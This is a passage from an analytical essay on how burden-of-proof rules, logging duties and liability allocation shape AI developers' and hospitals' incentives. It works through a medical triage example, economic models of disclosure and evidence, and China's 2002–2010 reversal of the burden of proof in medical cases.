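
Logging may still help the developer prevent injuries. If engineers who studied the logs could prevent more than 20% of the injuries, logging would pay for itself even under this rule. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the general idea that liability gives companies a direct financial reason to identify risks and test for them before release. But this incentive does not require anyone outside the company to see the results, so a developer could study its logs, fix the defect and delete everything.

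Fault liability can give a developer a reason not to learn about risks. A court usually asks whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a developer that never tested its system on younger women, for example, can say that it did not know of any risk to them. *The Foreseeability Paradox* (Rane, 2026) argues that the creators of AI systems are best placed to foresee harmful behaviour but currently have the least incentive to try. The obvious remedy is to judge developers by what they would have learned from reasonable testing.

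Rane also proposes legal presumptions, including one that AI should not be used for decisions with a significant possibility of harming people. A developer could rebut them with published analyses of how its model behaves, or with independent tests on a representative sample of real uses. Unlike strict liability, this would reward developers for learning about risks and sharing the results. It would do less to help the chest-pain patient find out what happened to her, since a test on a sample of patients may not include anyone like her.

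### A cheaper way to persuade a court

The developer again carries the burden of proof and pays only for defects, but instead of logging, it can now commission a €5,000 report that describes its testing procedures and quality controls. The report contains nothing about the injured patient, yet it persuades the court 70% of the time, whether or not there was a defect. The developer's expected cost is €5,000 plus 30% of €100,000, or €35,000, which is €25,000 less than with the log.

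If the report persuades the court with probability *p*, its expected cost to the developer is €5,000 + €100,000 × (1 − *p*). The log is cheaper only when *p* is below 45%.

The report also weakens the incentive to fix the system. Suppose a fix would prevent half of the injuries that defects cause, reducing the number of patients the system injures from 1 to 0.8 per 1,000. A developer with logs would save €20,000 in compensation, while one that relies on the report would save only €6,000 because it already escapes liability for most injuries.

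A developer whose defects caused fewer than 15% of injuries would still choose the log, because it would cost less than the €35,000 report. A developer that could hide unfavourable logs might want both the log and the report. It would show the log in the 60% of cases where the log clears it and use the report in the rest, at an expected cost of €37,000. If logging cost €5,000 less, this would be its best strategy, and patients would see only the logs that helped the developer.

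*Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties* (Sanchirico, 2001) shows how to tell useful evidence from this kind of paperwork. Its model assumes that firms lie whenever it suits them. Evidence can then influence their conduct only if a firm that has obeyed the rules can produce it more cheaply than one that has broken them.

In his example, complying with a regulation costs a firm $100,000. The regulator will fine the firm $130,000 unless it presents certain evidence, which costs $20,000 to produce if the firm has complied and $140,000 if it has not. A compliant firm presents the evidence, and a non-compliant one pays the fine because that is cheaper. Compliance therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it spends to comply. If the evidence cost $20,000 either way, every firm would present it and none would have a reason to comply.

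The €5,000 report fails this test because it costs the same whether the triage system is good or bad. A log passes only if it is hard to fake. If the developer can edit an incriminating log for €1,000, the log is little better than the report.

Sanchirico also concludes that evidence can deter misconduct even if the court learns nothing about what happened, as long as compliance changes the cost of producing the evidence. A legislature that cared only about careful conduct could therefore choose a form of proof that explains very little.

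Courts might also refuse to look at weak reports. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation* (Bull and Watson, 2018) distinguishes what a document shows on its face from what a jury infers from a party's decision to present it. In its example, a man suspected of robbing a store has a video that places him at a stadium 20 miles away, 40 minutes before the crime. He could have driven to the store in time, so the video itself proves little. An innocent suspect may withhold the video for fear that the jury will take it as a sign of guilt, while a guilty suspect shows it because he expects the jury to take it as a sign of innocence. If the jury believes that only innocent suspects would show such a video, it becomes more confident that he is innocent when it should become less confident.

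Bull and Watson conclude that a court worried about the worst case should exclude a document when the party's private knowledge could outweigh what the document shows. A developer's general report is a good candidate for exclusion if the developer knows far more about its system than the report shows. They also find that courts should sometimes admit several documents only together, which would stop a developer from presenting one flattering test and leaving out the others. A developer that knows the court will exclude its report also has a better reason to keep a log. This may be the main benefit of exclusion here, but Bull and Watson's model omits it because the model takes everyone's conduct before the lawsuit as given.

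Economic models cannot show how easily real courts are persuaded, and the 70% figure is a guess. Research on how organisations respond to other legal duties, and on how judges treat the resulting paperwork, offers better evidence.

### Silence as bad news

A court may be able to infer something when a developer produces no evidence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published what is now the standard argument. Suppose five developers have tested their triage systems and found that the systems miss 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of heart attacks. The developers can withhold these results but cannot falsify them, and everyone knows the results exist.

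Suppose five developers have results of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%, where lower is better. If all five kept quiet, the court would assume that each had the average result, 6%, so the developers at 2% and 4% would rather publish. The average among the remaining three is 8%, so the one at 6% publishes too, and then the one at 8%. Only the worst developer is left, and the court can infer its result from its silence. Economists call this process unravelling, and it can happen without a duty to disclose as long as the court is sceptical of developers that stay silent.

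Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why unravelling can fail. If the court does not know whether a developer has any results, a developer with bad ones can pretend to have none. In *Disclosure and Legal Advice*, Che and Severinov (2017) apply this to lawsuits in which both parties, one of them or neither may hold the evidence. They find that when hiring a lawyer is costly, parties with no evidence hire one partly to show that they have nothing to hide. This gives them "the right to be silent without prejudice", but parties with bad evidence can get it the same way.

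The earlier illustration shows how much depends on what the court believes about the developer's records. Suppose the patient carries the burden of proof on the balance of probabilities, and a share *p* of developers keep logs but show them only when the logs clear them. If a developer is silent, the chance that its system was defective is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − *p*)).

If no developers keep logs, the probability that a developer who produces none was at fault stays at 40%, and the patient loses. If half of developers keep logs, the probability rises to 57% and she wins. If 90% keep them, it rises to 87%. The verdict changes when a third of developers keep logs.

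This creates a tipping point when a third of developers keep logs. Below that share, developers without logs win in court, so nobody has a reason to pay for a log and the share falls to zero. Above it, developers without logs lose, and the remaining developers start logging because a log saves €40,000. Demougin and Fluet found that courts can get stuck with a bad presumption when evidence exists and parties withhold it. In this model, an industry can get stuck producing no evidence at all, and a court would be right to draw no conclusion from a developer's failure to present a log.

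A legal duty to log can push an industry past the tipping point, because the court then expects a developer to have a log. But a developer that ignores the duty can truthfully say that it has no log, and a court that believes this has no reason to infer a defect. Moving the burden of proof to the developer solves this problem, because a developer without a log then loses, whatever the reason it has none.

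The duty to keep a log also makes the shifted burden more effective. A court that knows the law required a log will wonder why the developer has brought a consultant's report instead. If this doubt cuts the report's chance of success from 70% to 40%, relying on the report costs €65,000, which is more than the log costs. Because the duty and the shifted burden strengthen each other, adopting both could do more than their separate effects suggest.

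### Evidence a developer can hide

*Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows how requiring developers to disclose all their evidence can backfire. A party that must reveal whatever it finds cannot expect to improve the court's opinion on average. In the illustration, a court that knows nothing about a case thinks there is a 60% chance that the system was free of defects. The log raises this to 100% in 60% of cases and lowers it to zero in the other 40%, so the average is still 60%. A developer that cares only about the court's average opinion therefore gains nothing from spending €20,000 on the log.

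A developer has more reason to investigate if it can hide bad results. Xu and Suen cite two similar findings. Steven Shavell concluded in 1994 that buyers and sellers who can find out what a product is worth before a sale gather more information when disclosure is voluntary. Dahm, Gonzales and Porteiro found in 2009 that forcing drug companies to disclose the results of clinical trials would deter them from running the trials. A developer could likewise be deterred from investigating a suspected risk, because an unfavourable result that it must disclose would help the next patient who sues.

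In Xu and Suen's model, the firm chooses how hard to look for evidence, and hiding bad evidence has a cost, such as the risk of a penalty or a damaged reputation. Let *x* be the chance that the firm finds evidence, *γ* the chance that the evidence points the right way, and *θ* the cost of hiding it, measured on the same scale as the court's belief. If the firm finds evidence often enough, it hides bad evidence with probability

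(1 − *x*)(2*γ* − 1 − 2*θ*) ÷ (*xθ*).

If evidence is right 90% of the time and the cost of hiding it is 0.2, a firm that finds evidence 80% of the time hides half of its bad results, while one that finds it 90% of the time hides only 22%. A firm gains less from claiming to have no evidence when it appears better informed.

A higher penalty for hiding evidence directly discourages firms from hiding it, but also discourages them from investigating. Courts then expect firms to know less and are less suspicious when they stay silent, which makes hiding more rewarding. Xu and Suen show that this indirect effect can outweigh the direct one, in which case higher penalties lead firms to know less and hide more.

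The argument depends on the assumption that the firm gains a little whenever the court's opinion improves a little. In a lawsuit, though, a defendant usually either wins or loses. Xu and Suen acknowledge that a party can sometimes benefit from evidence it must reveal in full. A developer that carries the burden of proof does benefit, because it loses every case without a log but wins 60% of cases with a log that it must always hand over.

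The warning about compulsory disclosure applies much more strongly when the patient bears the burden of proof, because a developer without logs then never loses. The EU will be close to this situation until the AI Act's logging duties begin, because its disclosure rules for defective products start earlier and the patient usually still has to prove the defect. A developer that has not yet built logging therefore has some reason to wait.

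The developer has less reason to create evidence if the hospital may also hold records. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) finds that each party invests less in evidence when others may supply some, even if their interests conflict. A favourable log helps the developer because the court would otherwise be suspicious of its silence. If the hospital's records will partly remove that suspicion anyway, the log is less useful to the developer. Investment can fall so far that the court would be better off hearing from one well-informed party than from two that each know less.

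*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) examines what happens once the parties have evidence, which depends on whether it costs more to disclose the evidence or to conceal it. Disclosure costs include lawyers' fees for sorting and redacting files, and the risk of revealing trade secrets. Concealment costs include fines, such as the $70 million an American regulator charged Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

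When concealing evidence costs more than disclosing it, each party discloses more if the other does. A developer with a bad log knows that the truth is worse than the court believes, so it expects the hospital's records to hurt its case, which makes hiding the log less worthwhile. When disclosing costs more, each party discloses less if the other discloses more. A developer with a moderately good log expects the hospital's records to help its case, so it withholds the log to save the lawyers' fees.

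This suggests that penalties for withholding logs would work better if they covered hospitals as well as developers. But Kartik and colleagues also assume that a party's gain rises smoothly with the court's opinion, and that the parties' pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed. The second assumption is doubtful if the hospital's file is largely a copy of what the developer's software displayed.

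Tests give developers another way to select evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) models a party that experiments in private and then chooses which results to show to someone who does not know how many experiments it could run. Under general conditions, the party does as well as if it could commit in advance to a test of its own design. In a simpler example, a defective triage system has a 10% chance of passing any one test. A developer that can run ten independent tests and show only the best result has a 65% chance of getting at least one pass. A log of the patient's visit is much harder to select this way, because the visit happened only once.

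### Conduct distorted by the wish for evidence

People who want good evidence can also change how they treat patients, customers and suspects. Parchomovsky and Stein (2010), in *The Distortionary Effect of Evidence on Primary Behavior*, argue that people will create evidence that helps them in court even if this harms others. In their examples, doctors order unnecessary and sometimes harmful examinations to document their diligence, owners of land or intellectual property let an infringement continue to prove greater harm, and police let a crime go ahead because a completed one is easier to prosecute.

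Parchomovsky and Stein concede that evidence created in this way makes cases cheaper to decide and verdicts more accurate, and that this benefit sometimes outweighs the harm. In other settings the harm is far greater. They see no easy way to eliminate the problem.

The distortion could affect which AI model a developer chooses. Suppose the developer carries the burden of proof and can choose between two triage models. The complex one injures one patient per 1,000, but no log can establish why. The simpler one injures more patients, but its log always shows the cause. As before, defects cause 40% of injuries in both.

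The complex model costs the developer €100,000 in compensation per 1,000 patients because the developer can never prove that the model was free of defects. The simpler model costs €20,000 for logging plus an average of €40,000 per injury, so the developer prefers it as long as it injures fewer than two patients per 1,000. At 1.5 injuries per 1,000 patients, choosing the simpler model saves the developer €20,000 but causes patients €50,000 more harm.

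Courts could reduce this distortion by treating the simpler model's worse record as a defect in itself, because a safer design was available. Strict liability would remove the distortion, because the developer would pay €100,000 for the complex model's injuries and €150,000 for the simpler one's. But it would also remove the log's value as proof.

The example assumes that the more accurate model is harder to explain, which is not always true. When a simple model performs as well as a complex one, the developer can choose the simple one to get better evidence without making patients worse off.

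A hospital's efforts to create evidence can also distort how its staff work. A hospital that expects to carry the burden of proof might make nurses type a justification every time they override an AI system's rating. The record would be useful if nurses had time to think about what they wrote. In a crowded emergency department, they might accept bad ratings to avoid the typing, or paste in the same sentence every time.

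### Less liability for more explainable systems

A 2025 proposal would reduce a developer's liability the better it can show how its AI system works. The proposal covers harms from risks that developers cannot fully eliminate, such as hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). *Optimal AI Liability for Unavoidable Risks*, a poster at a technical AI safety conference in Tokyo in April, and *Legal Liability for Unavoidable AI Harm Should Depend on Explainability* (2025), a talk in Chiang Mai in July, present the same game-theoretic model of this rule. Courts would use explainability benchmarks to judge whether a harm was unavoidable or came from poor design.

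The proposal would reward interpretability work even when no lawsuit is expected, which shifting the burden of proof does only indirectly. It might also help in cases like that of the street-cleaning robot's victim, where the cause is unclear even with a complete log.

The published abstracts do not specify how quickly liability should fall as benchmark scores rise. Suppose that a top score halves the compensation for an injury, from €100,000 to €50,000. A developer would then spend up to €50,000 per expected injury to earn that score, so genuine interpretability research costing €40,000 would be worth doing. But if the developer can buy a €5,000 tool that generates plausible explanations after the event, and these earn the same score, it will buy the tool instead.

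A benchmark score also describes the system in general, so the developer could earn its discount by explaining ordinary cases very well and still have nothing useful to offer about the chest-pain patient. She would then receive half her compensation, unless an insurer or a public fund paid the rest. A reversed burden of proof works better in this respect, because the developer avoids payment only by producing evidence about her case.

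Much therefore depends on who sets the benchmarks. The proposal relies on "industry-driven" standards so that the rules can keep pace with the technology. Developers know the technology best, and a legislature would probably update a benchmark too slowly. But a benchmark that is easy to meet would save every developer money, so an industry body would have a financial reason to keep it easy. Competition might not correct this, because injured patients are not the industry's customers.

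*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers that join a private governance scheme from tort claims over users' misuse of their models. One version replaces full protection with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care. A claimant would need the developer's records to rebut that presumption, so she would be in the same position as the patient at the start of the illustration unless the scheme required developers to keep those records.

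An easy benchmark would save developers much less money if courts or regulators used it only as a minimum. A developer that failed it would lose the right to argue that a harm was unavoidable, and one that passed would still have to produce evidence about the individual case. Rane's independent testers could help check the scores, if developers did not choose the testers.

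## Economic models of developers and deployers

The developer of a triage system decides how it works and what it can record, while the hospital decides when nurses rely on it and often holds the records of what they did with its ratings. When a patient is hurt, each can blame the other, and a court needs to know which of them has to prove what. Economists have mostly studied which of the two should pay, but some of their answers also apply to the burden of proof.

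### Why doctors follow opaque systems

*Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) compares two extreme kinds of medical AI, an "Oracle" that gives a diagnosis without reasons and an "AI Colleague" that explains its conclusions as precisely as another doctor would. In both cases, the doctor makes the final decision.

A doctor who rejects a correct diagnosis from the Oracle is liable for the patient's whole loss. A doctor who accepts a wrong one is in a much better position. Reaching the same conclusion as the system suggests that the doctor was not careless, unless the error was obvious, and the doctor can also argue that a defective system was misleading. The doctor might therefore pay only part of the loss, or none of it. With a loss of €100,000 and a doctor's share of €25,000 (both figures invented), the doctor pays:

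| | The Oracle is right | The Oracle is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor agrees | €0 | €25,000 |
| The doctor disagrees | €100,000 | €0 |

Let *p* be the chance that the Oracle is right, *L* the whole loss, and *X* the doctor's payoff from agreeing with a wrong diagnosis, which lies between −*L* and 0. The expected payoff is (1 − *p*)*X* from agreeing and −*pL* from disagreeing. The two are equal when

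*p* = *X* ÷ (*X* − *L*).

Here *X* is −€25,000, so the doctor is indifferent at 20%. At 90% accuracy, agreeing costs an average of €2,500 and disagreeing costs €90,000.

The threshold matters more if *p* is the doctor's own estimate in a particular case than if it is the system's overall accuracy, since no regulator would certify a system that was right 20% of the time. A doctor who has examined the patient and thinks the Oracle is 70% likely to be wrong would still be legally better off agreeing with it. If the doctor were fully liable for wrongly agreeing, the threshold would be 50%, and the doctor could choose the more likely diagnosis. Wei and colleagues call strategic agreement a form of defensive medicine. It also makes the hospital's log misleading, since the log would show that the doctor agreed with the system but not that the doctor had doubts.

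### When an explanation moves the liability

With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears the whole loss from any wrong decision, because the explanation offered a fair chance to spot the error. Agreeing every time then costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. Checking each diagnosis is cheaper if the doctor is diligent enough. Wei and colleagues measure diligence (*k*) and explainability (*E*) on scales from 0 to 1. They assume that the doctor catches a wrong diagnosis with probability *kpE*, and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). Checking pays when

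*k* > (1 − *pE*) ÷ ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*).

For a system that is right 70% of the time, the doctor needs a diligence of 0.81 if *E* is 0.5, but only 0.5 if the explanations are perfect. Wei and colleagues chose these formulas for illustration and did not measure any doctors. Under these formulas, small flaws in the explanations matter more when the system is very accurate. At 95% accuracy and an *E* of 0.9, the doctor still needs a diligence of 0.76, because there are few errors to catch and many correct diagnoses to reject by mistake.

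Wei and colleagues argue that once a system is accurate enough for certification, explainability matters more to the developer than accuracy. An explanation gives the doctor more control and therefore more of the liability. A developer could therefore want to explain its system even if it had no interest in helping injured patients find out what happened.

This motive does harm only when the explanation shifts liability without helping doctors catch mistakes. A nurse with thirty seconds per patient cannot do much with a page of weighted factors, but the developer can later point out that the page showed chest pain had almost no weight.

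A developer gains from this only if the hospital does not expect it. A hospital that knew it was taking on an extra €50,000 a year in liability would pay €50,000 less for the system. A court must also accept the developer's argument. Under the EU's product liability rules, a doctor's mistake does not reduce what the developer owes the patient, so the explanation would mainly help the developer recover money from the hospital.

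In Wei and colleagues' model, the developer remains liable when an explanation does not match how the system reached its conclusion. This should discourage made-up explanations, but the doctor would need access to the AI model to show the mismatch. A developer that uses its own explanation as a defence should therefore have to prove that it was faithful.

Explanations can also shift blame to the people a system makes decisions about. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) warns of this for counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result. If a hospital tells the chest-pain patient that describing her pain as severe would have produced a high-risk rating, she starts to look responsible for the outcome.

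Jurors may move blame in this direction without any explanation. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for harm involving generative AI. About 36% of them put some of the fault on the AI. They then learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and had to divide all the fault among the company deploying it, the person using it and the victim. Blame shifted from the AI to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the shift was calculated.

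### Whether buyers can judge accuracy

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models a developer and an expert, such as a doctor, who uses the developer's system. The developer decides how much to spend on accuracy and sets a price. The expert decides whether to buy the system, whether to pay to check its recommendation, and whether to go ahead with something risky, such as surgery.

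If the expert is liable for harm to patients, the expert takes that harm fully into account and checks recommendations whenever checking is worth the cost. But the developer then spends nothing on accuracy, because buyers cannot see the improvement and will not pay for it. If the developer is liable, it does invest, but the expert may check too little. (An expert with a reputation to protect may also check too much, or avoid useful risks.)

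De Chiara and colleagues find that making the expert liable can work better than making the developer liable only if it leads the expert to check the system. Once the technology is reliable enough, developer liability always works better. Their illustrative values imply that if a system is free of hallucinations between about 14% and 89% of the time, a liable expert would check it. Below that range, the expert would not use the system for risky decisions, and above it, the expert would trust the system without checking. Developer liability works better once the system is free of hallucinations at least about 65% of the time.

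This result depends on buyers being unable to observe the developer's investment in accuracy. If buyers could observe it, making the expert liable would lead to the right amount of both investment and checking. Trustworthy public evidence about accuracy would therefore remove the conflict between encouraging investment and encouraging checking.

*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) models a developer who chooses a system's accuracy and price. The user decides whether to buy a prediction, and then how much effort to put into judging whether acting on it would be worthwhile. If users judge accuracy correctly, the best rule is to make them fully liable, since they will pay more for a system that reduces their liability. If they overestimate accuracy, there is a case for making the developer share the liability.

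The two models give different results mostly because they make different assumptions about what buyers know. Take an improvement that would cost the developer €30,000 and prevent €80,000 of harm. A liable hospital that understood this would pay up to €80,000 more for the better system, so the developer would make the improvement. A hospital that could not tell the two versions apart would pay nothing extra. A hospital that thought the old version was nearly perfect might expect to save only €20,000, so the developer would not make the improvement. If the developer and this hospital each bore half the liability, the developer would avoid €40,000 of compensation and could charge €10,000 more, which would make the improvement worthwhile.

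This example leaves out how the hospital's behaviour changes. Obidzinski and Oytana show that giving the developer a larger share of liability can lead it to choose lower accuracy, because users put less effort into judging a more accurate system and the developer pays for some of the resulting mistakes.

Neither model includes a burden of proof or a decision about whether to keep logs. Some of the reasoning still applies, because a party that carries the burden and can never meet it pays every time, as if it were strictly liable. A hospital in that position would be careful about how it used the system, but the developer would have little reason to improve anything buyers could not see. This supports making the developer prove facts about accuracy and design. The argument is weaker for logging, since a hospital can usually find out before it buys whether a system keeps logs, and pay more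 for one that does, although it is harder to tell from a sales demonstration whether those logs are complete.

### Proving that someone checked

De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule under which the developer pays if the expert checked the recommendation, and the expert pays otherwise. The expert has to be able to prove the check to benefit from this rule, so it comes closest to putting a burden of proof on the deployer.

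It produces more checking than either of the simpler rules, and some of it is wasteful. For a low-risk decision, the expert may intend to go ahead whatever the check finds, and run it only to pass the liability on. With *m* as the chance that the check exposes a hallucination, *b* the chance of harm despite a favourable recommendation, *H* the size of the harm and *k* now the cost of checking, this is worth doing when

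(1 − *m*) × *b* × *H* > *k*.

If a harm of €100,000 has a 1% probability, a check that exposes 80% of hallucinations saves the expert an average of €200 in liability, while one that exposes only 20% saves €800. The worse check saves more because the expert stays liable for going ahead after a check finds a problem. A hospital under this rule would have a reason to choose a quick, shallow review and document it thoroughly.

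The rule works even less well if the court can verify that a check took place but not what it found. An expert with little reputation to lose could then discover a hallucination, ignore it, and still pass the liability to the developer. A log that shows only that the nurse clicked "reviewed" would allow this. Logging what the nurse opened and concluded would make it harder, but De Chiara and colleagues warn that such a rule may make litigation unreasonably expensive.

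The developer can also stop investing in accuracy once its system is good enough that experts stop checking it, because the developer then never has to pay.

### When both have to be careful

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, examine how to divide liability when several firms affect the same risk. If one firm's care can replace the other's, the firm that can prevent the harm more cheaply should be liable. If a court doesn't know which firm that is, the law can hold either one liable, provided the firms can bargain efficiently and shift the liability by contract. Dividing the loss equally leads to too little care, because each firm pays the full cost of its own precautions but its liability falls by only half of the harm they prevent.

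Often both firms have to be careful. The developer of a triage system has to test that it catches heart attacks, and the hospital has to train its nurses to read it correctly. In an example that Buiten and colleagues use, an accident costs €1 million and has a 5% chance of happening, which falls to 3% if both firms take care. Suppose care costs each firm €8,000. Both should take care, because together they would spend €16,000 to prevent €20,000 of expected harm. If they split the loss equally, being careful saves each firm €10,000, but only if the other is careful too, so a hospital that suspects the developer of skipping its tests has no financial reason to train its nurses.

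Buiten and colleagues point out that this can be avoided if firms can prove their efforts in court and a firm that offers no proof is fully liable. If the developer is careless, a careful hospital pays only the €8,000 for its own precautions, while a careless hospital splits the loss with the developer and pays €25,000 on average. If the developer is careful, the hospital pays €23,000 with care (including half the cost of the remaining accidents) and €50,000 without. The hospital therefore does better by taking care whatever the developer does, and the developer faces the same choice.

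This rule gives both firms a reason to keep records, because a careful firm without proof would pay as much as a careless one. It also divides the burden of proof sensibly. The developer would have to prove that it tested the system and delivered the updates, and the hospital would have to prove that it installed them and trained its staff. But the rule can lead firms to spend too much on care. With these numbers, both firms would still take care if it cost them €12,000 each, spending €24,000 in total to prevent €20,000 of harm.

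Buiten and colleagues oppose reversing the burden of proof in injured people's claims against developers, because it would shift too much risk to manufacturers. They prefer a lower standard of proof, possibly combined with disclosure duties or a requirement to collect data about how the system runs. One of their reasons is that AI systems may record events automatically, which could give victims better evidence than they would have for other products. Victims would have this evidence only if someone had chosen to build recording into the system.

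Nguyen and colleagues report that Colorado's 2026 law divides the loss between developers and deployers according to their relative fault in certain discrimination cases. Each firm then benefits from evidence of the other's fault, so a deployer with good logs can use them to bargain.

### Contracts over logs and losses

A hospital may have to prove something that only the developer can show, for instance that the model had not changed between its last safety test and the night a patient had a heart attack. If the hospital has no right to the developer's records, it can ask the court for them, but it loses on that point if the records do not exist.

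Nguyen and colleagues regard the split between developer and deployer as largely a matter for contracts, since both are likely to be corporations that can negotiate over risk. The hospital could ask for a right to the logs and for an indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to reimburse it for certain losses. Microsoft, for example, promised in 2023 to protect paying customers from copyright claims over what its AI produces. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise could attract customers and also commit Microsoft to preventing infringement, because it would have to pay for any that occurred.

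Besides letting the hospital see the log, a right to logs has to require the developer to create it, keep it for as long as patients can sue, and identify the version of the model. If the triage system sends data to another company's model, the log also has to show what that model returned. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this in a checklist for hiring systems under the EU's AI Act, so that investigators can reconstruct what each component contributed. *Acting with AI* (2026) also recommends standard formats and storage that reveals tampering.

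Even a well-drafted right to logs may be worth little if the developer fails to provide them. The hospital could sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show what the missing log would have proved, which is the problem the right was meant to solve. A better clause would require the developer to reimburse the hospital whenever a required log is missing. This would be a contractual version of the presumption that the EU's expert group proposed in 2019.

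The two firms will not always want a log, though. A hospital that has to prove it was not at fault might face ten claims of €100,000 each. Without a log, it would pay all ten. A log would cost the developer €200,000 and would show that the staff were at fault in three cases, the system in three, and nobody in the other four. The hospital would save €700,000, while the developer would lose €500,000, including €300,000 in compensation. Both would gain if the hospital paid the developer between €500,000 and €700,000 for the log.

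Suppose instead that the log would show the staff at fault in five cases, the system in four and nobody in one. The hospital would save €500,000 but the developer would lose €600,000, so no price for the log would suit both. Patients would receive almost as much compensation as before, and the log would mainly determine which firm paid it. The firms can settle that more cheaply by agreeing on a split in advance. An indemnity can therefore replace the evidence from a log, unless the firms also want the log to prevent injuries or to monitor each other. The firms cannot bargain away a legal duty to log.

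Deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, as *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes, so many hospitals will have to accept the developer's standard terms. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses a model to show why the terms of purchase matter. In the model, a developer chooses how easy its system is to audit and how much to spend on reducing harm. The deployer buys the system only if it meets a fixed minimum of auditability, then decides how closely to monitor it. The developer never exceeds the minimum, because doing so would cost money and produce evidence that could lead to penalties. Making the developer pay directly for harm gets it to prevent more harm, but auditability stays at the minimum.

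Switching costs increase expected harm. A hospital that cannot easily leave its supplier gains less from discovering problems, so it monitors less, and the developer does less to prevent harm. In Burnat and Davidson's numerical example, making it much easier to switch reduces expected harm by about 27%.

Their finding on auditability is discouraging, but in their model evidence can only hurt the developer, as is the case when the developer's opponent carries the burden of proof. If the developer carried the burden instead, it might offer more auditability than its customers demanded.

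The patient has no say in these contracts. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that contracts divide losses between developers and deployers without involving the person harmed, and that a firm that would not bear a loss will invest too little in preventing it. If a clinic signs away its claims against the developer and then goes bankrupt, a patient who can sue only the clinic may get nothing, and the developer would have had no reason to keep a log. De Chiara and colleagues point out that the law commonly stops firms from using contracts to limit their product liability. Making the developer prove facts about its own design would protect patients in a similar way, provided contracts could not shift that burden to the clinic.

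## What happened when other fields changed the rule

Lawmakers have changed burden-of-proof rules that affect doctors, lenders, prosecutors and car makers, so there is evidence of how people respond in practice as well as predictions from economic models. None of these changes was a controlled experiment, and most came alongside other reforms, so it takes some care to tell how much of the response the rule itself caused.

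### Chinese hospitals

Until 2002, Chinese patients who sued over bad treatment generally had to prove that the hospital had been careless. In April of that year, Article 4 of the Supreme People's Court's new evidence rules shifted the burden of proof on both fault and causation to the hospital. If a Beijing hospital had been sued for sending the chest-pain patient home in 2003, it would have had to show that the decision was reasonable or that earlier treatment would not have helped.

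A hospital in this position has a reason to write better notes and also to order unnecessary tests, the defensive medicine that Parchomovsky and Stein describe.

Chinese writers mostly report the second response. According to *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage*, the new rule lowered patients' litigation costs, but some hospitals responded to the pressure by practising defensive medicine. The article also cites behavioural research in which the threat of fault liability led doctors to choose more services, whatever their payment system. That research makes the account plausible but does not measure what changed in Chinese hospitals in 2002.

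Accounts from the time offer even less evidence. *Impact and Countermeasure of Inverted Burden of Proof in Clinical Practice* (2003), an article for medical teachers, complained that the rule had restricted the quality of clinical teaching and urged trainees and their tutors to study it. The article's summary gives no figures, though a hospital that must prove it was not at fault might well hesitate to let a trainee treat patients. Some of these complaints also began as predictions. The bibliography of *On Burden of Proof in Medical Negligence* lists an article from 2001, before the rule took effect, that linked defensive treatment to a shift in the burden of proof.

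The number of disputes did rise quickly. *Doctors in Chinese public hospitals* puts the average increase at 22.9% a year between 2002 and 2013, which compounds to almost ten times as many disputes by the end. The total doesn't show how much the rule contributed. Suing had become easier, but the increase also coincided with major health reforms after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and about 80% of disputes never entered the legal system. Families often preferred a private payment because it was quick, and hospitals paid to protect their reputations. The rule could still have influenced these payments, since a hospital that expects to lose in court will offer more.

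The evidence on unnecessary tests is also hard to interpret because Chinese public hospitals earned much of their income from drugs and tests in these years. A doctor who ordered an unnecessary scan might have been preparing for a lawsuit, raising revenue, or both.

Changes in medical records are just as hard to interpret. In September 2002, five months after the evidence rules took effect, new national regulations on medical accidents gave patients a right to copy parts of their records and banned hospitals from altering or destroying them. If Chinese doctors wrote fuller or more honest notes after that, the regulations might be a bigger reason than the change in the burden of proof. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare the tests ordered and notes written in the same hospitals before April, between April and September, and after September.

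The reversed burden did not make lawsuits simple either. *Medical Malpractice Dispute Resolution in China* (2018) opens with the case of a five-year-old girl who went into hospital in March 2003 with vomiting and twitching. Other hospitals later diagnosed her with signs of epilepsy. Her mother, who worked at the first hospital, sued it that May. The provincial high court decided the appeal in September 2010, after the reversed burden had ended. Courts relied heavily on expert reports, many of them written by practising doctors. A hospital might therefore have met its burden with a favourable report from fellow doctors instead of good ward records.

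### What replaced the Chinese rule

In July 2010 the Tort Liability Law returned the burden of proving fault to patients. Xi and Yang (2024), in *The Rise and Decline of the Reversal of the Burden of Proof*, attribute the reversal's decline to successful lobbying by the medical profession. This makes the repeal poor evidence that the reversal had failed, because doctors had an interest in ending it whether it had led to wasteful tests, better notes or simply more compensation.

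The 2010 law kept a presumption of fault if the hospital broke a law, regulation or treatment standard, hid the relevant records or refused to hand them over, or forged, altered or destroyed them. It also banned unnecessary examinations, so the legislature had evidently heard complaints about overtreatment, though not necessarily about the burden of proof. The law dealt less with causation. *COVID-19 Vaccination and Medical Liability*, a review of 18 countries, notes that the Civil Code of 2020 superseded the old rule that made the defendant disprove causation. The Code also extended the presumption of fault to hospitals that lose the records.

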